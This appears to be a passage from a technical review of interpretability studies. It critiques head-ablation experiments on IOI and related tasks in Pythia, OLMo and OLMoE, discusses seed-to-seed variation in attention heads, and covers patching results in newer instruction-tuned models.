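Selecting heads by attention alone also ignores what the heads write to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers attend to the indirect object just as name movers do, but they lower its logit. A test based only on attention groups the two together, and removing such a mixed group could well improve performance on the task, as it did in Pythia. Backup name movers add a further problem because they take over when the regular ones are removed, which hides the effect of the removal. Adding Elhelo and Geva's copying score to the selection would separate name movers from negative ones without running the model again.

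The OLMoE results depend on the choice of measure. OLMoE already scored the indirect object above the subject on 99.6% of prompts, but its first-choice accuracy was only 58.6% because some other word, such as a function word, often came first. Removing the previous-token heads must therefore have gained 26 points by pushing those other words down, since the two names were already in the right order on almost every prompt. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut the margin between the two names, which is the measure Wang, Variengien and colleagues used, from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu reads this as two separate mechanisms, one that picks the winner and one that sets its lead. A simpler reading is that the margin measures IOI, while first-choice accuracy also depends on every other word the model might predict next. On that reading, S-inhibition heads matter in all three models, as they do in GPT-2 small.

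### The other three tasks

Here is the most damaging group of heads for each task and model, with the loss in percentage points. "Task heads" are the five heads that attend most to the position the task seems to require.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, 82 | S-inhibition, 32 | name-mover, 18 |
| Greater-than | task heads, 69 | none above 1 | previous-token, 6 |
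| Successor | task heads, 38 | task heads, 81 | previous-token, 58 |
| Variable binding | task heads after a filter, 16 | previous-token, 32 | previous-token, 38 |

Xu stresses that no two of the twelve cells have the same main group at the same strength. That condition is easy to satisfy, since two effects will hardly ever be equal in size. Previous-token heads are the main group in five of the twelve cells.

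The greater-than task gives the clearest contrast. All three models answer 99.6% of the prompts correctly. Pythia relies on five heads for the task, and removing random heads from the same layers did not lower its accuracy in any of the ten draws. In OLMo, removing any group of heads lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, although removing the task heads cuts the margin between right and wrong years by 2 logits out of 5. A wide margin can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer, so the margin is a better measure than accuracy here too.

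A plausible selection of heads can be wrong. On variable binding, removing the five heads selected as Pythia's task heads raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five are mainly attention sinks on the first token, and Xu thinks their output was masking the answer. Excluding such heads from the selection gave a group whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where 78% of all heads are such sinks and some of them help perform the task.

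Xu's remedy is to also remove the selected heads one by one, which separates heads that help from heads that hurt. In OLMo's group for variable binding, three heads helped, one hurt and one did nothing. The advice is sound, but removing heads individually can understate the effect of the group, as Xu found in the induction paper. In a small model with a planted retrieval task, removing four heads together cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing only the most important one cut it to 60%.

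### Controls that fail in the first layers

The evidence in the successor row is much weaker than it looks. OLMo's five task heads are all in layer 0, and removing them lowered the score by 81 points. But removing five random heads from layer 0 lowered it by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. In Pythia, removing the random sets lowered the score by 21 points on average, with a range of 0 to 73.

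Xu warns that random heads from the same layers are a poor control when the selected heads are in the first two layers, because removing almost any five heads there is destructive. Venkatesh's Qwen2.5 results, which depended on layer 0, may have the same problem. That study took its random heads from the middle layers, so its control couldn't show whether this was the case.

The selection of heads is also doubtful for this task, because Xu looks for successor heads by their attention to the current token, while a successor head is defined by its OV circuit. In Pythia, the top pick gives 91% of its attention to the previous token and is the model's strongest previous-token head. The 38 points for Pythia's task heads and the 28 that Xu reports for its previous-token heads therefore partly measure the same head.

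Random controls can also mislead in the other direction. In the induction paper, one random set raised Pythia's accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight others averaged 8%. With only one random set, which is what many papers report, the conclusion could have depended heavily on which set was drawn.

### Do mixture-of-experts models lean on previous-token heads?

Ablating previous-token heads hurt OLMoE more than ablating any other group of heads on three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models build multi-step tasks on top of these heads because sparse experts need a stable way of routing information between positions. IOI would be an exception, since it is essentially copying a name. If this is right, Mixtral and DBRX, which are also mixture-of-experts models, should show the same pattern, and dense models shouldn't.

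Xu calls this a starting hypothesis, and the evidence for it is thin. On greater-than, OLMoE answered 30 fewer of 500 prompts correctly without its eight previous-token heads and 23 fewer without its five task heads. Measured by the margin, the task heads mattered slightly more. On variable binding, the dense OLMo also depends most on previous-token heads. Of the three tasks, only successor clearly sets OLMoE apart, and it is the one where the heads were selected worst.

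The proposed mechanism is also hard to follow. Attention moves all information between positions in both kinds of model, so it isn't clear why experts would need previous-token heads more.

### The claim that GPT-2 small can't do IOI

Xu also reports that GPT-2 small fails at IOI. The model ranked the correct name first on 13% of prompts and above the subject's name on 57%, which is close to chance. Wang, Variengien and colleagues based their entire IOI circuit on GPT-2 small, so one of the two reports must contain an error.

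The prompts don't seem to be the problem. Xu's template, in which two people went to a place and one gave an object to the other, matches the standard one almost word for word. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the same form, and the model preferred the right name on 99.6% of them.

The model is the more likely cause of the near-chance IOI result. The four-task paper doesn't specify which weights it used, but Xu's "GPT-2 124M" in the induction paper has the same shape as OpenAI's model and was trained separately. It was trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's training code, for 17,600 steps on a collection of web text called FineWeb. IOI accuracy improves with training. One of the GPT-2 copies that He and colleagues examined scored 80.7% after 25,000 steps, 97.3% after 150,000 and 99.2% at the end. Steps differ in size between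 projects, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but a model with little training could easily score near chance.

Because of the mix-up, Xu missed the best available check, since GPT-2 small is the model whose IOI heads researchers know best. Running the four selections on OpenAI's weights would show whether they pick out the known heads, and how much ablating each group hurts performance when the model uses the known IOI algorithm. If previous-token heads mattered most there too, the Pythia result would no longer look like evidence of a different circuit.

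### Training the same design again

Xu studied one trained copy of each model. Training Pythia 1B again from different random starting weights might also have produced different heads, so some of the variation between model families could be variation between training runs.

He and colleagues measured this for GPT-2 small. They took OpenAI's model and five copies that Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the company) trained with one recipe and different random seeds. They ran each model on pairs of IOI prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer switched to the other name. They tried every subset of each model's 14 most influential heads, and every pair among all 144 heads.

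| Model | IOI accuracy | Best pair switches the answer | Smallest set that works over 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 8.10, 8.6, 7.9 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 10.10, 8.4 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 10.7, 8.0 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 10.5, 8.7 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 10.0, 8.6 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 9.0, 8.7 |

The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Heads are numbered in an arbitrary order within each layer.

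He and colleagues present this as equal accuracy with different circuits. At a threshold of 95%, three of the copies need two heads and the other two need three. But the five copies are very similar. In each one, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads passes 90%, and it always combines a head in layer 8 with a head in layer 9 or 10. OpenAI's model has its S-inhibition heads and name movers at those depths. He and colleagues didn't check what the heads in the copies attend to, so we can only guess whether they are the same types. The copies that differ at 95% are only a few points above or below the cutoff, and the copy with seed 21 crossed it twice in the second half of its training.

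OpenAI's model differs from the copies. It needs three heads, all S-inhibition heads, and no pair gets even halfway. The copies have the same number of layers and heads, but they were trained on different text with a different recipe, and they divide each layer's attention scores by the layer's number. So these differences changed the circuit more than the random seed did. If changes this small can move the computation to other layers, the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE don't need an architectural explanation.

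The test covers only the last token, where the model chooses between the names. Earlier steps, such as detecting the repeated name, could vary more. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied all the heads. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, running each configuration 50 times, or five times if it was the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another run, measured by cosine similarity over 100 prompts. They then averaged these best similarities over all the other runs.

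In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average repeatability across runs was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were generally the least repeatable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Heads in the middle layers also resembled their neighbours least, so they have the specialised jobs. The induction and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are in the middle layers, so they may not appear in the same place in every run.

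These scores probably overstate how similar the heads are. The first token can attend only to itself, so part of every attention pattern matches automatically, and two heads that attend mostly to the first token score as similar even if they otherwise differ. Both effects are strongest in short prompts, and Bali and colleagues found that the match got worse as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Training with weight decay, which nearly all current models use, made the heads noticeably more repeatable.

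The largest differences between runs come from the planted retrieval task in Xu's induction paper. Six copies of an eight-layer model learned to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. One copy did it with four heads in layer 0, and the other five had their most active heads in layers 5 to 7. Removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 also hurt one of those five, so the copies overlap more than their most active heads suggest. The model is tiny and the task artificial, but the result shows that the depth of the heads used for a task can vary a lot between runs of one design.

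The heads that do a job can therefore differ between training runs, and how far their depth shifts seems to depend on the task. Nobody seems to have checked whether the most important type of head also changes between runs, and Xu's comparison depends on the answer. EleutherAI's Pythia suite would be a good place to check, because several of its models exist in nine versions with different seeds. Repeating Xu's four selections on those versions would give the comparison the baseline it lacks.

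### Newer models

He and colleagues also ran their test on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. All seven have rotary positions and gated MLPs, which makes them much closer to current designs than GPT-2 is. There are thousands of possible pairs of heads, so they could not try every set. Instead, they searched for small sets that switch the answer and verified them on fresh prompts, with a 5% limit on the chance of a false claim. The size of a verified set gives an upper limit on the number of heads needed, and testing all smaller sets gives a lower limit.

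| Model | Heads in the model | Heads that switch the IOI answer over 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 480 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 3 to 5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 768 | 2 to 4 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 1,280 | 2 to 4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 3 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 2 to 7 |

In every model tested, as in GPT-2 small, a handful of heads at the last token determine the answer, and their number barely grows with model size. This is the best evidence so far that the final step of indirect object identification (IOI) is as concentrated in newer designs as in GPT-2. Swapping head outputs is a better test than removing heads because the swapped outputs come from a normal run on a nearly identical prompt, so the rest of the model receives no unusual inputs.

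It shows how many heads are involved but not what they do. One could find out in an afternoon whether the verified heads are S-inhibition heads, name movers or something new by plotting where they attend and computing from their OV circuits whether they copy names.

The evidence for Llama, Mistral and Gemma is less complete. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) traced how Llama 7B keeps track of which box holds which object, and found the same circuit in fine-tuned versions of the model. The circuit survived further training, but there is no GPT-2 version to compare it with. Most of the evidence on the larger Llama models comes from Elhelo and Geva's labels, which describe what heads write but not which tasks use them. Gemma 2 2B has induction heads, according to the survey by Adler and colleagues, and so does Mistral 7B. Neither finding shows whether a longer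 circuit such as IOI reappears in these models.
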